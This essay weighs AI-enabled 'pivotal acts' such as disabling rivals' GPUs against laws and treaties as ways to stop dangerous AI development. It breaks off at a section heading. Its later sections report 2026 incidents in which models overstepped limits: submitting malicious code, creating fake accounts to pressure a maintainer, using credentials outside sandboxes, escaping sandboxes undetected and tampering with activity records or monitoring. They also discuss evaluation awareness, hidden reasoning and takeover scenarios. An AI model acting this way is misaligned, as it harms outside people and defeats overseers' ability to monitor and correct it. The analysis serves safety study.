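# Technical versus political and legal means of preventing dangerous AI development

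## What are the ways of stopping others from building dangerous AI?

In this debate, "dangerous AI" means a general-purpose AI system that could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, either because it pursues the wrong goals or because somebody misuses it. Even if one developer avoids building such a system, other companies and states can still build one. Researchers and policy writers have proposed two kinds of ways to stop them. In the first, a developer or a state uses its own powerful AI to stop the others' projects, for example by disabling the computers they need. The second relies on statutes, licences, courts, regulators and treaties. Choosing between them involves at least two separate questions, one about tools and one about consent, though people tend to treat it as a single choice between "technical" means (using AI) and "political" means (using law).

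### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define it as AI that performs at least as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to far exceed that level on many tasks, because current models already do.

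A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind set a higher bar, requiring a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, as any AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An AI that could do this through superhuman engineering skill but was poor at law and poetry would meet the treaty's definition but not DeepMind's.

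Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations that its training did not cover.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it labels speculative. Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and many of the proposals rely on controlling those chips.

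### Why one safe AI is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that building a harmless AI does not by itself prevent others from building a dangerous one. He compared such an AI to a sponge, which does nothing dangerous but would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods, he guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thought an agreement among the big players to hold back would buy time, but that weaker and weaker players would keep reaching the same point unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

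People who reject Yudkowsky's remedy accept this part of his diagnosis. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a 2023 essay, describes the risk as an evolutionary problem in which the outcome depends on whether anyone ever builds an unsafe system, however many safe ones exist. Yudkowsky concludes that someone must use an aligned AI to stop others from building unsafe ones, while the essay argues that governments must regulate.

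The best evidence that others catch up concerns cost. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed about 200 models and 40 tests on one scale of capability, then separated the gains due to extra compute from those due to better software. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious factor of three, and note that the amount of compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the cost of training to a fixed level of capability falls between 4.5-fold and 9-fold a year. If that continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost between about $140,000 and $1.1 million in three years.

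An older case suggests that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls slightly more slowly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, a fall of a little over threefold a year. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

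Running a finished model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. This matters because a latecomer may not have to train a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well such open-weight models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose makers keep the weights private. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. One test used a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model less than seven months older,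 at roughly half the price per run. Developers cannot take back weights they have published, and users can remove the safeguards.

Other measurements of the lag differ somewhat. Epoch AI found an average of four months across general capabilities in the first part of 2026. Its later comparison of cyber capabilities, listed in its *Open-weight models*, found six to seven months in October, so it is not clear that the gap is still closing. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones. Public tests probably understate the lag, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

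This evidence does not prove that a second AGI would follow the first within a year. Well-funded companies build the leading open models, so the lag figures are weak evidence about small groups, and the falling costs are better evidence. Followers may also learn from the leader's products, for instance by training on their outputs, and they would lose that help if the leader kept its strongest system secret. AISI declines to predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

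Even so, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability is enough to cause problems for any fixed limit. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a rule based on an absolute level of capability will cover more and more small developers, and perhaps one day private citizens, while a rule that applies only to the current leaders stays manageable. The draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a model as capable as GPT-4 could be trained within that limit less than two years after GPT-4 was. An AI's danger presumably depends on what it can do, regardless of what the leading developers have built by then, so a lasting limit has to tighten over time or be combined with measures that slow research.

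### What tool, and whose consent?

An AI-enabled intervention is any use of a powerful AI to stop others from building dangerous AI. The best-known version is the pivotal act, a single large action after which nobody else can build a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs. He uses it to show roughly how much power an actual pivotal act would take, and does not recommend it. The political and legal means to the same end are statutes, licences, export controls, courts, regulators, treaties and diplomatic pressure.

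Proposals for stopping others from building dangerous AI differ in the tool they use and in whose consent they need. The tool may be a powerful AI, conventional force such as bombs and spies, or law. A plan may need no consent beyond the actor's own, or it may need the consent of one government or many. The people whose projects it would stop may or may not be among those who consent, so the table has a separate column for them.

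| Means | Tool | Whose consent it needs | Do those it stops agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory's AI disables everyone else's chips | Powerful AI | Nobody's beyond the laboratory's own | No |
| A government orders an AI to do the same | Powerful AI | One government's | No |
| A state sabotages a rival state's data centre | Conventional force | One government's | No |
| Allied states bomb an outsider's data centre | Conventional force | Several governments' | No |
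| A licence that every developer in a country must hold | Law | One government's | Not necessarily, but their own country's law binds them |
| Export controls that keep advanced chips from foreign buyers | Law | One government's, or those of a few supplier countries | No |
| A treaty that bans training above a set amount of compute | Law | Many governments' | Member states do |
| The same treaty, with an AI that watches for violations | Law and a powerful AI | Many governments' | Member states do |

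A "unilateral" action is one that a single actor takes without the others' consent, and a "multilateral" action is one that several actors take by agreement. This distinction doesn't depend on technology. Export controls involve no AI, yet they bind foreign companies and states that had no say in them. A treaty with AI monitoring could require very difficult engineering and still depend on every member's agreement. The rows also overlap because laws ultimately rely on force. A licensing requirement has little effect unless somebody can shut down a developer who ignores it.

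The 2023 essay on regulation describes some of the overlaps between technical means and political or legal ones. A state that carried out a pivotal act would, according to the essay, be imposing an extreme and illegal form of regulation. States that used aligned AI to help enforce hardware rules would be doing something close to a pivotal act, and probably a legal one.

Much of the argument still mixes the question of which tool to use with the question of who consents to its use. In the discussion below that essay, one commenter called the pivotal act "borderline insanity" because it would need a nearly infallible superintelligence and would be "an incredibly unilateral act of essentially compulsion on all of humanity". The objection about infallibility concerns the tool, and would apply just as much if a hundred governments ran the superintelligence together. The objection about compulsion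 concerns consent, and could also be made against a missile strike on a rival's data centre. Another participant replied that the term was meant to make people spell out what they would do with an early AGI instead of leaving the decision to the machine, which doesn't settle who should approve the plan.

Yudkowsky holds that [only a powerful AI could stop others from building dangerous AI](#), because the people who want to stop them have no better means than the developers do.

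If he is right, the first developer to build such an AI might act alone simply because nobody else has one. That depends on who holds the AI at the time, which could instead be a government or a group of governments.

### Withstanding dangerous AI instead of preventing it

A different approach is to assume that somebody will build dangerous AI and prepare the world to withstand it. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation. They describe harm as a chain in which a developer creates a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, a first harm follows and wider damage comes after. Restrictions on AI act on the start of this chain, and adaptation acts on the rest. In their example, a criminal uses an AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to its computer systems. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognise such emails, and keep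 false documents on its servers so that a successful thief learns less.

Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to restrictions. Adaptation suits harms that a society can survive and learn from. Extinction would leave nobody to repair the damage, so any defence against it has to work every time.

Another commenter on the 2023 essay thinks an aligned AI could defend against a hostile one that appeared later. If the aligned AI could do research and run industry and security forces, it could use its head start to build an enormous industrial base, partly in space. The hostile AI would then have far too few resources to compete, even if its technology were as good. The defenders could block engineered diseases with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation, and could find the flaws in their own software before an attacker with fewer resources did. If a weapon could let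 a small group destroy a large civilisation, the defenders would discover it first and could then enforce a ban.

This challenges the shared premise most directly, since it makes the first safe AI a lasting protection. The essay's author doubted it, because the public would want to restrain such a build-up and because an AI able to take over the world might arrive before one able to build industry in space. The commenter also conceded that growth this fast could let its owner disarm rival states, at which point defence would be hard to tell from an AI-enabled intervention.

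### Why the comparison matters

The choice of means affects where limited money and skilled people should go. If only an AI-enabled intervention can stop everyone, alignment research is urgent, because nobody can safely use an AI that they cannot direct. The 2023 essay argues instead that without such an intervention, the world would need almost the same regulations whether or not a few laboratories had solved alignment, so people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation first. The commenter who trusted in defence answered that doubt about misalignment is the biggest obstacle to a ban, which would make research that demonstrates the danger one of the best ways to get a law passed. The essay's author replied that the doubters he meets readily believe an AI could have the wrong goals, but have trouble believing that it will soon be powerful enough for that to matter.

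## Why would anyone think a powerful AI is needed to stop the others?

Yudkowsky gives his reasons in points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*. Put as premises, they are:

1. Weaker and weaker developers become able to build an AI that could kill everyone, even if the strongest ones hold back.
2. An AI that is safe only because it is weak does nothing to stop those developers.
3. So while one developer or a handful have AGI, somebody must use it for a pivotal act.
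4. There are no weak pivotal acts. An AI that could stop everyone else could also kill everyone, so its makers cannot count on its weakness to keep them safe.

It follows that somebody has to align a very powerful AI on the first try, since a failure at that level would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky thinks this technical route is the only one. He thinks it could work in principle but will probably fail, because researchers are not on course to manage it.

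The falling costs and short lags described above support the first premise, and few people dispute the second. People have mostly argued about whether one large act is necessary and whether only a dangerous AI could carry it out.

### How much time the leader would have

Yudkowsky had estimated the time limit in September 2021, in a long online debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment. The debate was later published as a transcript. Yudkowsky said that in the best case there would be a period of three months to two years when very few actors had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to a lethal level. Somebody would have to act within that period, before too many others had the code.

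Recent measurements support the shorter end of his range. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Followers also seem to need much less compute than leaders. Kimi K2.5, an open model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much training compute, though it labels that figure speculative.

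A short lead makes the problem more urgent and Yudkowsky's solution harder. A developer with a seven-month lead would have only that long to align its AGI, convince itself that it had succeeded, and then stop everybody else.

### Why a weaker AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky thinks the people who want to stop dangerous AI are only about as capable as its developers. If they knew how to stop it, they could do so today without a powerful AI. Since they don't know, they need an AI that can do things they could not have worked out themselves, and such an AI is dangerous if its goals are wrong.

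Yudkowsky adds that nobody can train an AI to do one such thing and leave it unable to do others. He compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The developer also could not practise the real task, because people would notice long before a thousand failed attempts.

In the 2021 version of Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" example, an AGI designs tiny self-replicating machines that find and melt the world's GPUs and do nothing else. He calls this a mild overestimate of the power required to stop others from building dangerous AI. He rejects it as a plan because machines operating in the open world would have to get an enormous number of details right, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. He uses it to test alignment proposals by asking whether a proposed method could align an AI powerful enough to shut down every GPU. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals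 fail immediately, either because the resulting AI would be too weak or because one that strong would not be easy to align.

He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, for which an AI would be easier to align. He did not name it, because it too was far outside what politicians and the public would consider. That makes the argument hard to check. The fourth premise is that no weak pivotal act exists, and the main evidence is that people have looked for one and not found it. Outsiders can't judge how good the search was, or whether the unnamed act would work. One commenter, who had asked for a workable example and never seen one, thought the people who believed they had one might be deluding themselves.

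Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if an AI that only proved mathematical theorems could somehow save the world. That would immediately become the obvious thing to work on, he said. He thought an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by storing a vast number of shallow patterns, without the kind of general reasoning that worries him. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop other developers, and AI's progress in mathematics since then has not changed that.

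Ngo suggested another candidate, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than designing tiny machines, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo thought an AI that solves intellectual problems might be safer than one that acts in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, so this distinction makes no difference once a powerful mind is producing the outputs.

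A more worrying candidate is an AI that is very good at finding flaws in software. One commenter supposed that such an AI could disable rival projects after a month of work, with far less general ability than Yudkowsky has in mind. This is the most plausible weak act in these discussions, given how fast AI's cyber abilities have grown, but it is still far from proven. AISI's test networks have no active defenders, so a good result there is weak evidence that an attack would succeed against a well-defended laboratory. Even if the attack worked, the victims could repair their systems and start again.

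### What the act would have to achieve

A pivotal act has to reach every project that could build a dangerous AI and keep working for as long as the danger lasts. The people who carry it out, or at least their means of enforcing it, also have to survive whatever governments do in response.

The first two conditions are demanding. Suppose that 20 projects could build a dangerous AI, and that an act has a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the act would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each one.

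Now suppose there is a 10% chance in every later year that somebody rebuilds a project in secret and gets away with it. The chance that nobody has done so after five years is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Multiplying this by the earlier probability gives an overall chance of about 0.21. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of projects.

| Projects to stop | Chance of stopping all of them | Chance that none exists five years later |
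|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Yudkowsky wants somebody to act while few others have AGI. They probably also understate the chance that a single AI-enabled act would succeed. A method that worked on one data centre would likely work on most of them, so the outcomes would not be independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of stopping all 20 would be 0.95. This advantage of having one overwhelming capability helps much less against rebuilding, since anyone who started again would know what had happened to the earlier projects and could plan around it.

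Because computing power is concentrated, an act to stop dangerous AI development would have fewer owners to reach. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, so the 29% that those five companies did not own was nearly as much as the whole world had a year earlier. Stopping only the biggest owners would therefore leave everyone else with enough hardware to repeat most of what the leading laboratories did in 2024.

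The same growth makes hardware quick to replace. If the stock tripled in a year, about two thirds of the computing power in use at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If something had destroyed every AI chip at that point but left the factories intact, they would have replaced them all in 18 months at the 2025 rate of production. Epoch AI has found, however, that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth had continued, replacement would have taken about eight months. A pivotal act that set the world back eight to 18 months would roughly restart Yudkowsky's time limit.

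Yudkowsky and his commenters reached the same conclusion without the figures. One commenter wrote that melting the GPUs would not count as a pivotal act unless somebody also prevented the manufacture of new ones. Yudkowsky wrote that even destroying every chip factory on Earth would not be pivotal, because he thought people would rebuild the factories within a generation or find better algorithms that let the surviving computers run an AGI. A commenter objected that ten years would be worth a great deal if the alternative was catastrophe in six months to two years, since researchers would have five to 20 times as long to solve alignment.

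Whether delaying dangerous AI by ten years would count as a "pivotal" act depends partly on the definition. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, reserves the term for good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win", and warns against using it more loosely. A delay would qualify only if people could do something decisive with the time.

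To last longer than that, an act would have to include continuing enforcement. Other commenters pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and that chip designers could study what the machines detected and build something they would miss. The AI would then have to keep watching for new designs and stop those too, perhaps for decades. This would turn the single act into a permanent police force under whoever controls the AI. One commenter concluded that any team able to do this would in effect have to become a world government.

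Governments would have strong reasons to resist. A participant in one of these discussions expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as it acted. If that happened, enforcement would end or pass to a government that wanted to use the AI for other purposes.

### One act or many contributions?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems could well disempower humanity, and that persuading everyone not to build them is a policy problem of a kind that states have often failed to solve. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could help in several ways, none of which has to be decisive on its own. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up what he calls "free energy",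 the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. Unpatched software and profitable work that nobody has yet done would be examples.

In another invented example, a 5% chance of catastrophe every year for ten years adds up to about 40%. If several modest improvements together halved both the yearly risk and the number of dangerous years, the total would fall to about 12%, even though no single improvement ended the danger.

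But two of Christiano's three contributions depend on other people. Better alignment research protects the world from a careless developer only if that developer uses it. A demonstration of danger has to persuade someone with the power to stop the developer, so it still depends on law and diplomacy. Only the third, which is a form of defence, works against a developer who ignores everyone. Christiano's reply therefore gives good reasons to doubt that the world needs one decisive act, but someone would still have to deal with the last reckless project.

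This stems from a disagreement about how suddenly AI will improve. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps. If he is right, one developer might have an AI far more capable than anyone else's, and that developer's next actions would decide the outcome. Christiano expects gradual progress, including in AIs' ability to do research. He thinks that before any AI could build the machines in Yudkowsky's story, other AIs would already have transformed human research or caused a catastrophe by more ordinary means. On this view, no laboratory would ever have the only important AI.

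The evidence so far is mixed. AISI described the cyber abilities of two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's view. But the models came from rival companies in the same month, so neither was alone in front. This fits Christiano's view better, at least for now. It would be weaker evidence for his view if AI sped up its own development so much that a lead of a few weeks was decisive.

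Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, takes a position between them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but thinks that many institutions could together bring about the same result through what he calls a pivotal process. They would have to solve many coordination problems, and he does not say that they will. He prefers this approach mainly because he thinks a laboratory planning to act alone would make its relations with other laboratories and with armed forces more dangerous.

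Some people are suspicious of decisive acts because they think complicated situations rarely end through one heroic deed. A comment under *Pivotal acts means something specific* argues that a general rule like this doesn't help anyone recognize an exception, and that the lack of past pivotal acts is weak evidence because AGI has no real precedent. The reply is fair, but it shows only that a decisive act might be necessary, which is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

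### Defending instead of stopping

The third premise also assumes that a dangerous AI will succeed once somebody has built it. If defenders could reliably beat such AIs, or deter people from using them, nobody would need to stop every project.

The best reason for optimism is that the first hostile AIs may not be very strong. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why an AI might attack before it was likely to win. It might overestimate its chances, have a goal much smaller than control of the world, or expect its developer to replace it within months and prefer a small chance of success to none. Defenders would then face beatable opponents first and could learn from them. The essay also argues that an AI's routes to power are fairly predictable. It would exploit flaws in computer systems, manipulate people, and gain control of resources or infrastructure,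 so defenders could work on those weaknesses in advance.

A stronger attacker could avoid fighting on the defender's terms. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI that guards a house. It can't just wait at the door, because another AI might cut off the electricity or destroy its processor from a distance. To be safe, it would have to watch and control a very large part of the world, possibly all of it. If Thiessen is right, full defence would need nearly the same reach as a pivotal act.

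Defence also has to keep succeeding. If defenders had a 99% chance of beating each of 100 hostile AIs, the chance that they beat them all would be about 0.37. But the comparison with the 20 projects makes defence look a little harder than it is, because a weak AI that won one encounter might do terrible damage without killing everyone, and the survivors could improve their protection. The chance of survival would be as low as 0.37 only if every attacker were strong enough to kill everyone with a single win.

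Deterrence looks harder still. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many groups each control an AGI that obeys them. Whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while its AI rapidly improves itself and its weapons. The threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who can't be found or who expects to win before anyone retaliates. Even if attackers are easy to find, the threat doesn't deter a developer who wrongly believes its AI is safe, because that developer isn't planning an attack.

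### Could people do it without the AI?

The argument that the act must be too hard for humans depends on a judgement about politics. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that if stopping everyone did not require superintelligence, people could do it now, but that as far as he could tell no such act existed. Governments acting together have the physical power to close data centres and chip factories, but he doubted that they would use it.

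One commenter defended that doubt by pointing to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned it, even though people understand plagues, the research has no giant industry behind it, and there were plenty of proposals for regulating it. He asked why governments would do better with AI. About a year later he decided he had been somewhat too confident. He still expected no ban, but governments had moved slightly closer to one.

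Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, changed its plans in 2023 and made policy one of its main objectives. It did so because, according to MIRI (2024), the release of ChatGPT had led to much more discussion of extinction risk, including among policymakers, and meaningful regulation now seemed more likely. MIRI described this as a glimmer of hope, but said that public opinion would have to shift further before the world changed course.

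MIRI's update also has a footnote that is hard to reconcile with the original argument. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares both believe that people at their present level of ability should not try to align such an AI at all. They would rather make humans more intelligent first and leave alignment to those smarter successors. That could take decades, and somebody would have to hold back dangerous AI in the meantime without the aligned AGI that the 2022 argument required.

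## What goes wrong if one developer tries to stop the rest with its own AI?

If a developer plans to stop every rival project with its own AI, the AI may do something the developer didn't intend, and by then it may be too powerful for anyone to correct. The plan can also do harm long before the AI exists, because employees, rivals and governments will react once they hear of it.

### Why the first real attempt is also the first full test

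Engineers usually make complicated machines reliable by letting them fail and fixing whatever broke. A developer could do some of this with an AI meant to disable other people's chips. It could build a copy of a rival's data centre, let the AI attack the copy and study the AI's mistakes. But it could not test the whole operation without actually carrying it out.

The developer therefore has to judge from small trials how the AI will behave in the real operation. If an AI had a 1% chance of going wrong each time, it would get through 300 independent trials without a fault only about 5% of the time, so a clean record of that length is decent evidence that the true rate is lower. This reasoning fails if the real operation differs from the trials in ways that matter. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that it must differ, because developers have to train the AI where a mistake kills nobody and then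 rely on it where a mistake could kill everyone. Researchers call such a change between training and use a distributional shift.

An AI that behaves well in training could still behave badly in use, because training rewards what an AI does, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose a developer trains an AI to attack only the machines on an approved list, in a laboratory where it can't reach any others. The AI may have learned to respect the list, or it may have learned to attack everything it can reach. Both versions would get perfect scores, so the developer would find out which one it had built only after connecting it to the internet.

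More worryingly, the AI may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. An AI with goals of its own would benefit from doing this until it was strong enough to win. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI would turn on it during the real operation. It runs ten tests, each with an even chance of exposing such an AI. If the AI passes all ten, the developer can lower its estimate to about 0.02%. But if a treacherous AI would recognise 95% of the tests and behave well in those, each test would have only a 2.5% chance of exposing it, and ten clean results would lower the estimate only to about 16%.

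Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that they can't learn much about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects weaker AIs to fail in instructive ways, which researchers can study as in any other field. This is a good answer to total pessimism, and it suggests giving stronger AIs harder jobs gradually, so that each job goes only slightly beyond what developers have tested. But a developer with a lead of a few months, who has to stop everyone else before losing it, has little time to do that.

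### Can people check the AI's plan before using it?

Christiano also argues that people can usually check a proposal far more easily than they can produce one, and he thinks this holds for research in almost every field. If so, an AI could suggest ideas that no human would have found, and people could reject the bad ones without trusting the AI. Mathematics is the clearest case, since a proof may take years to find, but a computer can check it quickly once somebody has written it in a formal language. Software flaws are similar, because anyone who receives a report of one can test it on a spare machine.

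Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that having people check an AI's output before using it would not help with a pivotal act, because no output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check. A plan to disable the world's AI chips might have thousands of steps, with effects that depend on how other people and their machines respond. A flaw the AI hid in the plan on purpose would also be much harder to find than an accidental one.

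Christiano is probably right about much of alignment research, and about defences such as software repairs, where people can test each piece separately and discard any that fail. His point applies much less to a single act that relies on surprise. The developer can't ask outsiders to review a secret plan, and it has to finish its own review before its rivals catch up.

### How far could developers trust their models in late 2026?

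The most direct evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and ran the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, though nobody came to harm. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

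AISI's researchers then recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had done this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

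An AI that had to disable rival projects would need these hacking skills and permission to attack some real systems. It would have to distinguish those systems from all others and leave the others alone. Mythos 5 crossed a much simpler boundary in about a fifth of the runs.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four other tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it, so people were partly to blame. Anthropic also identified two recurring faults in Claude's behavior. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

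Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A first scan picked out 9.2 million in which the model might have had internet access, and Anthropic used Claude to review them. The result suggests such behaviour is rare in ordinary work, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet.

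The incidents made Anthropic less certain of its models, and it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the detailed argument and lists what could make the rating wrong. For example, models might notice tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. A sudden change would be especially bad for a developer planning a pivotal act, whose evidence would come mostly from weaker models.

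The next models behaved better in tests. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a new model has crossed a line.

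A rate of 3.1% is a big improvement but still far too high for an operation that nobody can repeat. If an AI faced 22 situations like those in the test, with a 3.1% chance of breaking the rules in each, it would have about an even chance of breaking them at least once. This comparison is harsh, because the testers chose tempting situations and most such breaches would do little damage, but a worldwide operation would probably involve many more than 22 decisions.

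It is also unclear how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over why newer models did better than Mythos 5. Training may have improved them, or they may have realised they were in a test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test.

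A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic also searched its own audits for cases where a model treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did. It found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic barely estimated how much this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave unusually well. It might also behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real people partly because it had decided they weren't real. An AI that made the same mistake during a pivotal act could do enormous damage without wanting to deceive anyone.

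A developer who doesn't fully trust its AI can monitor it, usually by having another AI review its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this is getting less reliable. A monitor learns less from a model's written reasoning when the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网.

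AISI also instructed models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, running without its safeguards, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to leave the weakest sandbox, it got out without raising an alarm 45% of the time, while earlier models had succeeded less than 15% of the time. This result is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1%, which measures what the model does unprompted rather than what it can do when instructed. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But a pivotal act would require the developer to give its AI the access that a sandbox is meant to block.

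OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Its agents have tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. 凤凰网 reported that their written reasoning stayed transparent in those cases, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

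Better training may fix these faults, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers can tolerate this in ordinary products, because they can find the contexts where training failed and train again. A pivotal act would be a new context, and if training failed there, developers would have no chance to correct it.

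The July incident looks more like recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal than an attempt to seize power, and none of this shows that current models have the goal of seizing power. But that recklessness would be enough to rule out giving such a model control of an operation against the world's data centres. It also makes the first kind of failure, in which an AI does the wrong thing, a present problem as well as a theoretical one.

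### What the intention does before anyone acts

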